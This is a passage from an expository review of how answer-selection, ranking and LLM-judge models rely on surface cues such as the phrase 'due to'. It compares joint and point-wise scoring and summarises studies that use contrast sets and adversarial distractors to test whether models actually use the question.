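One of Zhang and colleagues' examples resembles the bridge question. For "What kind of colors are in the rainbow?", the point-wise model chose a sentence that calls red, yellow and blue the primary colours. They suggest that this sentence best matched the pattern of the question, which asks for a kind of colour. The answer-support model chose a sentence that lists the rainbow's seven colours, as two other candidates also did.

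This kind of support helps when several candidates contain the right answer. It would not help with the bridge question, where only B mentions cracks. If the list also contained two more sentences about high winds and cancelled ferries, the support might go to A. The transformer that compares candidates does not receive the question as input, so it cannot check whether the sentences that agree are about the right event. In the decomposition, a joint model adds a term that depends on the candidate and its competitors but not on the question.

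Simply giving a model more text did not help either. When Zhang and colleagues joined the question and six candidates into one sequence and had RoBERTa choose among them, precision at 1 on WikiQA fell to 78.2%, almost four points below the point-wise model. Replacing the usual loss with a ranking loss did not significantly improve results either, which agrees with the results for Cosinet.

*In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) describes a later system that reads candidate sentences together. It ranks passages, then uses a transformer to pick one sentence from all those in a top passage. Its accuracy on web questions was 55.4%, compared with 48.9% for TANDA. This result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing candidates, because the new system also had the surrounding passage as context, and ranking whole passages instead of sentences accounts for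 a good part of the gain. The paper also reports that the sentence-picking step reaches 99.98% on passages that contain an answer, and attributes this to the small number of sentences to choose from. The high score could also come from some regularity in how the passages were cut or labelled, and removing the question would be a simple way to check.

The benefit of reading candidates together also depends on how many there are. Dedov (2025), in *JointRank*, argues that point-wise models suffer from "ranking bias" because they score each document without the context of the others, but that list-wise models get worse with large sets. On a standard search test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 57.7 out of 100 when it ranked all the documents in one prompt, and 70.9 when it ranked small overlapping groups and the results were combined.

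### Higher accuracy is not less shortcut use

None of these gains shows that a joint model relies less on phrasing, because a model can also improve by using more cues. Li and colleagues' comparison includes a clear case of this, in which separate scoring was more accurate.

A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to choose among actions, such as which software tool to use. Point-wise versions read the situation with one action at a time, and set-wise versions read it with all the actions together. On the Open-Jev benchmark, the best point-wise version chose correctly 62.60% of the time and the best set-wise version 41.60%. On another benchmark, which tests the choice of a software function, the set-wise version did better, scoring 93.41% to the point-wise version's 91.14%.

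Most of the 21-point gap on Open-Jev came from a single video game. Each of its 105 steps offers the same seven moves, and a running jump to the right is correct almost every time. The point-wise models chose that move in 89.5% of the steps, and the set-wise models never did. Because the test has 500 items, this difference could account for up to 19 points of the gap. Li and colleagues think that the point-wise models had a general preference for the content of that option, while the set-wise models, which answer with a letter, seemed to prefer certain letters.

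The term g(c) describes a preference for one option regardless of the situation. This preference raised accuracy here only because the same move was nearly always correct. In another Open-Jev task, where the correct action varies, the point-wise lead was smaller, at 71.1% to 61.7%. These figures can't establish which design is more prone to shortcuts in general, because the versions differed in prompt and answer format as well as in what the model could read. Li and colleagues also describe their results as exploratory.

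### Cue reliance under both designs

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both designs on responses that carry misleading cues, using language models to judge which of two responses to an instruction is better. In the pairwise design, the judge reads both responses and picks one, while in the point-wise design it rates each separately and the higher-rated response wins.

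The examples came from MT-Bench and the adversarial part of LLMBar. MT-Bench consists of ordinary responses with human preferences. In each adversarial LLMBar example, one response follows the instruction and the other looks better on the surface but does not follow it. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with the human label.

| Judge | LLMBar, read separately | LLMBar, read together | MT-Bench, read separately | MT-Bench, read together |
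|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 51.55 | 60.65 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 54.64 | 67.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 61.72 | 67.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 52.29 | 69.41 |

Every judge did better on ordinary examples when it read the responses together, but worse on misleading ones. GPT-3.5 preferred the misleading response more often than not, scoring well below the 50% expected from guessing. If separate scoring were the source of the problem, one would expect reading the responses together to improve results on the misleading examples.

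Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge shown two responses together compares them on whatever differs most visibly. They also had judges explain their choices, and examined 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described what was wrong with the response that the judge then chose.

A further experiment supports their explanation. GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge rose from 36.05% to 54.23% when it analysed each response without seeing the other and then used both analyses to choose. It reached only 37.62% when it wrote the same kind of separate analyses with both responses in view, so the improvement apparently came from keeping the responses apart. GPT-4o scored 86.21% with both procedures, so stronger judges may have little to gain from this separation.

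The results on MT-Bench may overstate the benefit of reading responses together. The separate ratings there were whole numbers on a short scale, which produces many ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 gave both responses the same rating although one was better. When it compared the two directly, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell the responses apart, but its separate ratings were too coarse to show the difference.

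Coarse ratings can hide a reliance on cues in the same way. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) finds that models judging recorded speech consistently prefer louder recordings in direct comparisons, but that this preference is often weak when they rate each recording separately. One judge's ratings hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence to both ends of a recording, yet it almost never chose the longer version in direct comparisons. Other judges did not show this bias against added silence.

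Direct comparison also produces a winner when the candidates are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models gave competing responses average ratings that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often changed their pick when asked again.

Unlike these judges, a trained answer selector isn't limited to whole-number scores. It therefore rarely produces ties, and even a tiny preference for "due to" decides the ranking when the candidates are otherwise equal. Scoring candidates separately may therefore not protect a selector as it seems to protect a judge. Jeong and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models instead of training them on labelled candidates, so their results don't show which design learns more cues from the same data.

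### Shortcuts that need more than one candidate

A joint model can also use shortcuts that depend on comparing the options. For example, if the question is "What did the inspectors recommend?" and three candidates each give a date while a fourth says "They advised closing the bridge," the model can choose the fourth because it is the odd one out. It can also eliminate candidates that seem to say the same thing, on the assumption that only one can be right. A point-wise model can do neither, because it scores each candidate without seeing the others. The partial-input results of Balepur and colleagues are compatible with such strategies, but their models may have been inferring the question instead.

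A model can use a phrasing cue without comparing candidates. A point-wise model that adds a fixed amount to the score of any candidate containing "due to" will pick the only candidate with that phrase as reliably as a joint model that looks for it across the whole list. Joint scoring therefore leaves this shortcut available and adds others.

Whether a model learns to compare candidates seems to depend on its training data. Li and colleagues tested this with two artificial tasks, one of which was to choose the tool with the median price. Among prices of 2, 5 and 8, the answer is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the answer is 2. A model that scores each price separately must rank 2 and 5 the same way both times, so it can't get both right. The set-wise model could have solved both, but after general training it chose correctly only 25.8% of the time across the two tasks, close to chance. When examples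 of these tasks made up 10% of its training data, it reached 99.7% on similar examples and 90.0% on examples with new prices and descriptions.

An answer selector might likewise learn elimination only if elimination helps on its training data. It helps more on multiple-choice tests with exactly one right option than on collections such as WikiQA, where several sentences can be correct and ruling one out gives little information about the rest.

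## What do contrast sets show about whether a model uses the question?

Any model that scores each price separately fails the median-price task in the previous section, and a similar pair of items can show that a model ignores the question. The tester keeps the candidates, edits the question so that a different candidate becomes right, and checks whether the model changes its choice. Researchers call a group of test items that differ by such small edits a contrast set. Unlike a partial-input test, a contrast set gives the model complete, ordinary input, so missing text can't explain a wrong answer.

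### How researchers build contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made contrast sets for ten existing datasets by slightly editing items from each test set, usually in a way that changed the right answer. An edited item keeps most of the original's incidental cues, so a model that follows those cues will tend to repeat its old answer.

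Language-processing researchers who knew the datasets well, and had usually built them, made the edits. Gardner and colleagues advise against leaving this work to crowd workers, because it is hard to explain to outsiders what a dataset is meant to test. They also advise against trying out each edit on a model, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

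One of the datasets, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time by asking whether a candidate answer is likely. In one example, the passage describes Tom as an alcoholic and the question asks how often he drinks. The candidate "Every other night" is likely. In the edited passage, Tom has very healthy habits, so the same candidate becomes unlikely. A model that judges the candidate by its wording alone gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two items wrong.

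To catch such models, Gardner and colleagues report consistency as well as accuracy. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, while consistency is the share of groups in which it gets every item right, including the original. Suppose a test has 100 pairs. A model that gets exactly one item right in each pair has 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. A model that gets both items right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the rest also has 50% accuracy, but its consistency is 50%.

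The table shows results for the five datasets that involve answering questions about a passage. Gardner and colleagues tested one model per dataset, each at or near the best available at the time. The scores for original and edited items use each dataset's usual measure.

| Dataset | What it tests | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
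| Quoref | working out whom or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES | applying a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |

The edited items may have been harder than the originals. When the researchers tested each other on samples from two of these datasets, their scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. The models lost about 15 points on each, so extra difficulty might account for nearly half of the drop on Quoref but only a fifth on ROPES.

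These averages also don't isolate the effect of the question, because many of the edits changed the passage. On DROP, the researchers changed words in questions, such as "shortest" to "longest", but they also changed the order of events in the question or the passage. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the passage. The model scored 47.3 on items with reordered events and 67.5 on items with an extra reasoning step, so it may have relied on the usual order, which is a different shortcut from ignoring the question.

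### A contrast pair from the bridge example

The three candidates for the bridge question can form a contrast pair in which only the question changes. The right answer to "Why did the bridge close in March?" is B, the sentence about cracked cables, and the right answer to "Why was the ferry cancelled?" is A, "The ferry was cancelled due to high winds." The candidates stay in the same order, so a model that chooses by position will also get at least one of the two questions wrong.

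A model whose ranking ignores the question ranks the same candidate first for the bridge question and the ferry question. The correct answer is B for the bridge question and A for the ferry question, so the model gets at most one right, and its consistency on any set of such pairs is zero. This assumes that the model breaks ties the same way each time. A program that guesses at random gets both right one time in nine on average.

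A model can fail the pair without ignoring the question. The scores of the invented model in the previous section depend on the question, but it fails this pair because it strongly prefers A's wording. Failing the pair therefore shows only that the question had too little influence to change the model's choice.

Passing the pair also does not prove that the model worked out why the bridge closed. It may only have learned to associate bridges with cables and ferries with winds. The ferry question is also easy for a model that uses word overlap, since A repeats "ferry" and "cancelled". Asking "Why did the boat not sail?" instead would remove that overlap.

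To find out whether "due to" drives the choice, the tester also has to move the phrase from candidate A to candidate C. Candidate A can become "Winds were high, and the ferry was cancelled", which still gives the reason and keeps the words it shares with the question. Candidate C can become "The bridge closed in March, and due to public pressure it reopened in June", which explains the reopening but not the closure. Pairing each of the two questions with each version of the candidates gives four items.

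| Question | Candidate with "due to" | Right answer | Choice by connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the bridge close in March? | A | B | A |
| Why was the ferry cancelled? | A | A | A |
| Why did the bridge close in March? | C | B | C |
| Why was the ferry cancelled? | C | A | C |

A model that uses the question changes its choice when the question changes and keeps it when the phrase moves. A model that relies on a connective gets only one of the four items right, because it changes its choice when the phrase moves but not when the question changes.

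A model's scores can show a reliance on phrasing that is too weak to change its choice. For the ferry question, A's score may reasonably fall a little when "due to" is removed, because the reason is less explicit. For the bridge question, the phrase is no evidence that A is right, so a large fall would point to a shortcut.

Models can also react to other kinds of rewording, so this test needs a control that changes the sentence but keeps the phrase, such as "Due to high winds, the ferry was cancelled". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed whether language models answered correctly for up to 23% of questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built 350 families of five questions each, using changes such as double negation and the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini had a base accuracy of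 98.9% but a consistency of 60.3%. Without the control, a tester could mistake such instability for reliance on "due to".

### Mirrored questions in Balanced COPA

No published study appears to have run this four-item test on a sentence selector. The closest experiment with mirrored questions is in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), which uses COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of a premise. The researchers kept the two alternatives of each training item and wrote a new premise that made the wrong alternative correct. For the item about the stained shirt, the new premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so the correct alternative changes from "I bleached the shirt" to "I patched the shirt".

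Five fluent English speakers wrote 500 mirrored items, which together with the 500 originals make up Balanced COPA. Each alternative is right once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't predict the label. The majority answer from crowd workers was right for all 100 sampled original items and 97 of 100 sampled mirrored ones. The workers agreed less on the mirrored items (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the originals (0.97).

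Using the measures of Niven and Kao, the researchers had found several cue words in the original alternatives. The word with the highest coverage was "a", which appeared in only one of the two alternatives in 21.2% of the training items. That alternative was right 57.5% of the time. By the formula given earlier, choosing the alternative with "a" gives an accuracy of only 51.6%. Avoiding the alternative with "the" gives a slightly higher accuracy, 51.9%, because when only one alternative contained "the", it was right just 38.8% of the time. A RoBERTa model that saw only the alternatives reached 59.6%, so it must have used more than one such word.

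The researchers labeled 190 test items easy because this model solved them in all three of its runs, and labeled the other 310 hard. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa on complete items from each of three sets: the original set, all of Balanced COPA, and a half of Balanced COPA that matched the original set in size. They tested all of the models on the original COPA test set.

| Model | Training items | All | Easy | Hard |
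|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT evidently used the cues when it could. When trained on 500 balanced items instead of 500 original ones, it lost seven points on the easy items and gained about one on the hard ones. But it still scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so it had also learned something about causes and effects. Niven and Kao's BERT model did worse, falling to chance on argument comprehension once the cues were gone. The researchers suggest that COPA is an easier task because simple word associations solve much of it.

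They also conclude that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on the cues, but their data are less clear. After training on the original set, RoBERTa scored 6.3 points higher on easy items than on hard ones, a statistically significant difference. An older system never trained on COPA showed the same gap, so the easy items may be easier for reasons other than the cues. However, RoBERTa's gap shrank to two points with 500 balanced training items and vanished with 1,000, which would be surprising if the cues had played no part.

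The role of "a" itself is uncertain. The researchers measured how strongly each word in the input affected BERT's scores, and compared BERT trained on the original set with BERT trained on Balanced COPA. The influence of "woman" fell the most, followed by "mother", "went", "down" and "into", but "a" was not among these five words.

The researchers mirrored only the training items, so they could not measure consistency on mirrored test pairs. Han and Wang came closer in the test described earlier, where they asked for both the cause and the effect of the same premise.

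### When the question changes and the answer doesn't

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) distinguish two errors in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. An oversensitive model changes its answer when an edit preserves the meaning, and an undersensitive model keeps its answer when an edit changes the meaning. They note that most earlier work had looked for oversensitivity. A selector that follows "due to" makes both errors in the four-item test, because its choice changes with the phrasing but not with the question.

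Looking for undersensitivity on a large scale requires many edited questions, each with a known new answer. *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) describes a program that produces them. It breaks a question into reasoning steps, changes or removes a step, writes a new question from the result and works out its answer. For example, it changes a question about which group in a census is smaller, people or households, to one about which is larger. As in the bridge pair, the possible answers stay the same but the right one changes.

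The program generated over 72,000 items from three reading datasets. Crowd workers checked a sample and judged at least 85% of the items from each dataset valid. Models scored 13 to 36 F1 points lower on the generated items than on the original questions. TASE, a model built on RoBERTa, fell from 83.5 to 54.8 on DROP, and READER, a model based on BERT, fell from 82.2 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. Geva and colleagues summarise consistency as below 40%, which matches TASE's 35.7% but not READER's 43.1% on the full set of generated items.

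Flawed items explain only a small part of these drops. READER scored 58.1 on items the crowd workers had approved and 54.5 on a comparable sample that nobody had checked. Consistency also depends on group size. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get every item right in 73% of groups of three but only 31% of groups of eleven.

READER's worst results look like undersensitivity. One type of edit changes, for example, a question about whether two people are both opera composers to one about whether neither is, so if the original answer is yes, the new answer must be no. READER's score fell by 80 to 90 points on yes-or-no questions with this and one other type of edit, although it nearly always gave a yes-or-no answer. Guessing would have scored about 50%. A model that kept answering yes despite the word "neither" would get almost all of these questions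 wrong.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 questions from existing multiple-choice datasets instead of writing or generating edits. They tested 12 large language models, and none appeared to rely on shortcuts in the answer options when it also had the question. This is the clearest evidence that a model can do well on the options alone, as in the partial-input tests, without relying on those shortcuts when it sees the full item. It doesn't rule out a small bias towards a phrase such as "due to", which might affect only close cases.

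### Pairs that differ by a negation

Contrast sets for search engines are closer to answer selection, because the model has to rank given texts. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ mainly in a negation. According to one passage, for example, cheaper alloys replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada"; according to its pair, they replaced it throughout both countries. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a question that the other passage could not answer. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so the score measures consistency within pairs.

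Random ranking gets both questions right 25% of the time, and most of the rankers did worse. Models that compare separate vectors for the question and the passage scored below 12%. Models that process the question and passage together, like the BERT selector in the first section, scored between 22.4% and 50.6%. Three people who each ranked ten sampled items made no mistakes.

A score below 25% means a ranker often puts the same passage first for both questions, as in the proof above. Such a ranker may still be good at telling passages about nickel from passages about bridges, so the score doesn't show that it ignores questions in general. The two questions in a pair are often nearly identical, so a ranker can use most of the question and still miss the few words that differ.

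Newer models do better. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original results and added language models that read both passages at once and rank them. GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.3%. Reading the passages together was not enough by itself, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored only 46.3% and a small Llama model was close to chance. A model from Jina that scores one passage at a time reached 65.2%.

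*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rankers on the same questions, but with each pair of passages placed among many other search results. The rankers included Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage separately from 0 to 4, and BGE, a smaller model trained for ranking. The baseline combined the scores of three search methods.

Their figures show how much information consistency can add to accuracy. If a model's accuracy on a set of pairs is a, its consistency is at least 2a − 1, a minimum reached when no two errors fall in the same pair. If its errors are independent, its consistency is about a². The table lists both values with the measured results.

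| Ranker | Accuracy per question | Lowest possible consistency | Consistency with independent errors | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search baseline | 52.3% | 4.6% | 27.4% | 10.8% |
| BGE | 69.8% | 39.5% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 54.9% | 60.0% | 59.0% |

The baseline was about as accurate as a coin flip, but it got both questions right in only a tenth of the pairs, compared with about a quarter for a coin flip, because it usually preferred the same passage for both questions. BGE showed a weaker form of this pattern, while Qwen's errors on the two questions in a pair were almost independent. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović propose a similar comparison called relative consistency, which is 100% when no equally accurate model could be more consistent.

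Qwen's remaining failures were largely due to its coarse grades. It gave both passages the same grade in 27% of the cases, so their order came from the search baseline. These ties accounted for 61% of the remaining failures.

Some failures may also be due to the labels. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of the questions, the reviewers judged the two passages equally good for 19 and could not settle four more. Bian and colleagues could compare 52 of the clear preferences with the official labels, and five disagreed with the label. The sample is small, but it suggests that the perfect human score in the original study, based on ten items, is too high a standard.

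### Objections to edited test items

The people who write the edits have to guess which changes matter. If they don't suspect that the phrase "due to" is a cue, they won't write an edit that moves it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model lacks a skill but can't confirm that it has the skill, because no set covers every relevant edit.

Edits can also introduce new cues. In early trials for *NevIR*, crowd workers tended to copy words found in only one of the two passages, which would have let a ranker solve the pairs by word overlap, so Weller and colleagues banned such words from the questions. The ban worked, and a method that only matches words then scored 2%. But it also made word matching look worse than it would on questions people write freely. Similarly, a model trained on many of the generated "neither" questions could learn to answer no whenever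 it sees "neither".

A model that improves on one kind of edit may not improve on another. When Geva and colleagues added generated items to TASE's training data, the model's consistency on generated DROP items rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. On the edits that Gardner and colleagues had written by hand for the same dataset, its F1 score rose only from 60.4 to 61.1.

Van den Elsen and colleagues found the same problem with negation. Training on *NevIR* pairs substantially raised Mistral's score on that test but not on ExcluIR, which has questions such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. They note that the model may have learned a shortcut specific to the *NevIR* data. Of the four models they trained, only MonoT5-base improved on both tests. They attribute this partly to its size, but Mistral is about 30 times larger and did not improve on both.

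## What do adversarial distractors show about the cues a model follows?

An adversarial distractor is a wrong candidate answer, or an extra sentence in a passage, that a tester writes to include a cue the model may be using. The question and the right answer stay the same, unlike in a contrast set, where the edits usually change the right answer. If the model switches from the right answer to the distractor, the cue is a likely reason.

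Adding a candidate also lowers the accuracy of random guessing, for example from 33% with three candidates to 25% with four. It is therefore better to compare results between different distractors than to compare results before and after adding one.

### A two-by-two test

A tester can make this kind of comparison with the bridge question, "Why did the bridge close in March?" The tester pairs the right answer, "Inspectors had found cracks in two cables", with each of four invented distractors in turn.

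| Topic | With "due to" | With "after" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge | "Ferry traffic doubled due to the bridge closure in March." | "Ferry traffic doubled after the bridge closure in March." |
| Something else | "Ferry traffic doubled due to the music festival in June." | "Ferry traffic doubled after the music festival in June." |

None of these sentences explains the closure. They differ only in topic and in whether they contain an explanatory connective. "After" doesn't count as one because it gives an order in time, not a reason. By asking many questions like this, a tester can count how often a model chooses each type of distractor. The table shows the errors that four invented models might make per 100 questions.

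| Model | Bridge, "due to" (e₁) | Bridge, "after" (e₂) | Other topic, "due to" (e₃) | Other topic, "after" (e₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows phrasing | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Follows word overlap | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Responds only to both cues together | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows neither | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Two averages summarise each row:

phrasing effect = (e₁ + e₃)/2 − (e₂ + e₄)/2

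overlap effect = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − (e₃ + e₄)/2

The phrasing effect is 40 for the model that follows phrasing and 0 for the model that follows word overlap. The overlap effect is 0 for the first model and 40 for the second. For the model that responds only when both cues are present, both effects are 20, although neither cue causes extra errors by itself. Such a model may not distinguish cause from effect. The model with 40 errors in every column may not have learned that cracks can close a bridge, or it may use some other cue, such as sentence length.

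Two more versions of the test would make the results easier to interpret. A model that doesn't connect cables with bridges may reasonably rely on "due to". The tester can check for this by making the right answer easier, as in "Inspectors had found cracks in the bridge's cables". If the phrasing effect remains, ignorance is a less likely explanation. The sentences about the bridge also match the question in both meaning and wording. To separate the two, the tester can use a distractor such as "Ferry traffic doubled after the crossing shut that spring", which keeps the meaning but removes most of the shared words.

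Researchers have mainly used distractors to study word overlap, not connectives.

### Added sentences in reading tests

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced the method for question answering. They added a sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD. The sentence looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. They built it in four steps:

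1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing some words with opposites and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
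4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang added one of the approved sentences at random in the milder form of the test. In the harsher form, they tried all of them and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Most harmful added sentence |
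|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The 13-point fall for people comes mostly from the harsher procedure, which takes the worst result from up to five versions of a question. Each version is another chance to make an ordinary mistake. With a random sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models lost almost 29.

The wrong answers also suggest that the added sentence misled the models. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the models had answered correctly before the sentence was added and incorrectly afterward. In 96.6% of these cases, the model took its answer from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

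Word overlap with the question probably explains much of the distractor's effect. For one model, questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those it still answered correctly with the distractor present, but only 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word in a short question removes a large part of the overlap, so the model should be less likely to choose the distractor. But the distractor also contains an answer of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question, so a model that relies on matching answer types could choose it too. This test does not separate the two cues.

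The 16 models date from 2017 or earlier, before BERT. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) examined word overlap more directly in BERT. They trained it on ordinary SQuAD data and then shortened the sentence containing the answer. One version kept only the answer and the content words, other than names, that the sentence shared with the question. For example, a sentence about an event at the Moscone Center in San Francisco became "Was located San Francisco".

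BERT's F1 score fell only from 88.2 to 86.4 when the text kept the content words it shared with the question. It fell to 72.3 when the text kept shared names instead, and to 65.9 when it kept shared function words such as "the" and "in". A short fragment may make the answer easier to spot, but this can't explain why the kind of word mattered so much. BERT could evidently find most answers from shared content words without a grammatical sentence around them.

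The cuts also removed any connective that was not in the question. BERT could therefore answer most of these questions without them, but the scores combine all question types, so this may not be true of why-questions.

Cao and colleagues then edited each paragraph, substituting synonyms for words that the right sentence shared with the question, such as "looked into" for "investigated". They also added a distracting sentence that kept the shared words but involved different people or things and gave a different answer. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and for SpanBERT, a related model that they used in a larger size. The altered sets contain somewhat fewer questions than the originals.

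| Dataset | BERT, original | BERT, altered | SpanBERT, original | SpanBERT, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.2 | 50.9 | 94.0 | 65.5 |
| NewsQA | 65.6 | 53.5 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Natural Questions | 79.3 | 55.3 | 83.1 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 39.1 | 81.6 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 65.4 | 54.2 | 74.4 | 70.0 |

On SQuAD, the distracting sentence alone lowered BERT's score to 70.9, and the synonyms alone lowered it to 67.7. These losses of 17 and 21 points add up to about the 37 points that BERT lost with both changes. Making the right sentence less similar to the question thus lowered the score about as much as adding a similar wrong one. In answer selection, a model can therefore rank an ordinary wrong candidate above a right answer that paraphrases the question, even without a deliberate distractor.

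### Query words in irrelevant passages

Models that rank search results can also score a text highly because it repeats words from the query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted search queries into randomly chosen passages and strings of random words. Four rerankers scored these texts against the top 100 results of a keyword search. The table shows how often an altered text with one copy of the query reached the top five.

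| Reranker | Random passage | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6% | 33.8% |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| RankT5-base | 8.5% | 21.9% |

The random words contain no information apart from the query, so the rerankers must have treated the query's words as a sign of relevance. Random words were better than real passages at fooling three of the four rerankers. Tamber and Lin suggest that a coherent passage on another topic may counteract the query words in a way that meaningless text doesn't.

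Language models that graded the same texts from 0 to 3 almost never made this mistake. GPT-4o gave none of them a 2 or 3, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave those grades to at most 1.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a reranker has to put something in the top five, while a grading model can give every text a low grade. But every query had at least one relevant passage, and the differences are large.

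The judges were much less strict when Tamber and Lin added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage. GPT-4o still graded 97.9% of these passages 2 or 3, and Llama 59.5%. Tamber and Lin count these high grades as failures because search results could then include unwanted content. The grades are easier to defend for answer selection, since the passage still contains the answer. They show that the judges tolerate irrelevant text, but not that the judges choose passages by a superficial cue.

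Larger models were not consistently more resistant to distractors. MonoT5-large (770 million parameters) promoted strings of random words more often than MonoT5-base (220 million), and the two promoted random passages about equally often. GPT-4o is generally the stronger of the two judges, but it rated passages with an unrelated sentence higher than the other judge did.

Training may matter more than size. Tamber and Lin also tested two versions of E5, a model that compares separate vectors for the query and the passage. The version without training on labelled search data ranked random passages containing the query in the top five 18.4% of the time, while the version with that training never did. When the query appeared twice, the rates were 28.7% and 31.3%, respectively, so the extra training raised the amount of overlap needed to mislead the model but did not stop it from following the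 cue.

All four rerankers score passages one at a time, so these results can't show whether a joint model would be more resistant.

Some words can also affect a ranking regardless of the query. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, searched for words that move a document up or down the ranking when added to it. About half of the words that moved documents up came from the query. Others, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", moved documents up for many different queries, while "acceptable" often moved documents down.

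This resembles the effect that "due to" might have, but Wang and colleagues report that the recurring words were rare in the collection and did not predict relevance well. A model can therefore react strongly to a word even when its ranking data only weakly linked that word to relevance. If a selector showed a large phrasing effect in the two-by-two test, the tester would still have to check whether "due to" was more common in right answers than in wrong ones in the training data, because the effect could be a quirk of the model rather than a learned shortcut.

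### Distractors for questions about causes

Two benchmarks from 2026 use distractors to test whether language models can identify causes. The first comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, asked teams to build systems that find the direct cause of a news event. Each question comes with a collection of documents, about 20 on average, and four options, and more than one option can be right. To discourage shortcuts, the organisers used three kinds of wrong option:

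- Temporal distractors are events that happened after the event in question.
- Semantic distractors share names or keywords with that event but did not cause it.
- Background distractors are indirect causes or long-standing conditions.

One question asks why videos of an assassination circulated on social media. The correct answer is "A man fired twice at Shinzo Abe." The wrong answers include the arrest of the suspect and Abe's appointment to a government post in the early 2000s. A system that relies only on Abe's name can't distinguish the shooting from the appointment.

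A system gets one point for choosing exactly the right options, half a point for choosing some of them and no wrong ones, and nothing otherwise. The 19 systems on the final leaderboard averaged between 0.30 and 0.95 points per question, with a median of 0.78. The best systems evidently handled most of the distractors, but they relied on multiple models or extra steps. The winner retrieved evidence, had a language model reason about it, and then corrected inconsistent answers. The leaderboard gives only one total per system, so it doesn't show which kind of distractor caused the errors.

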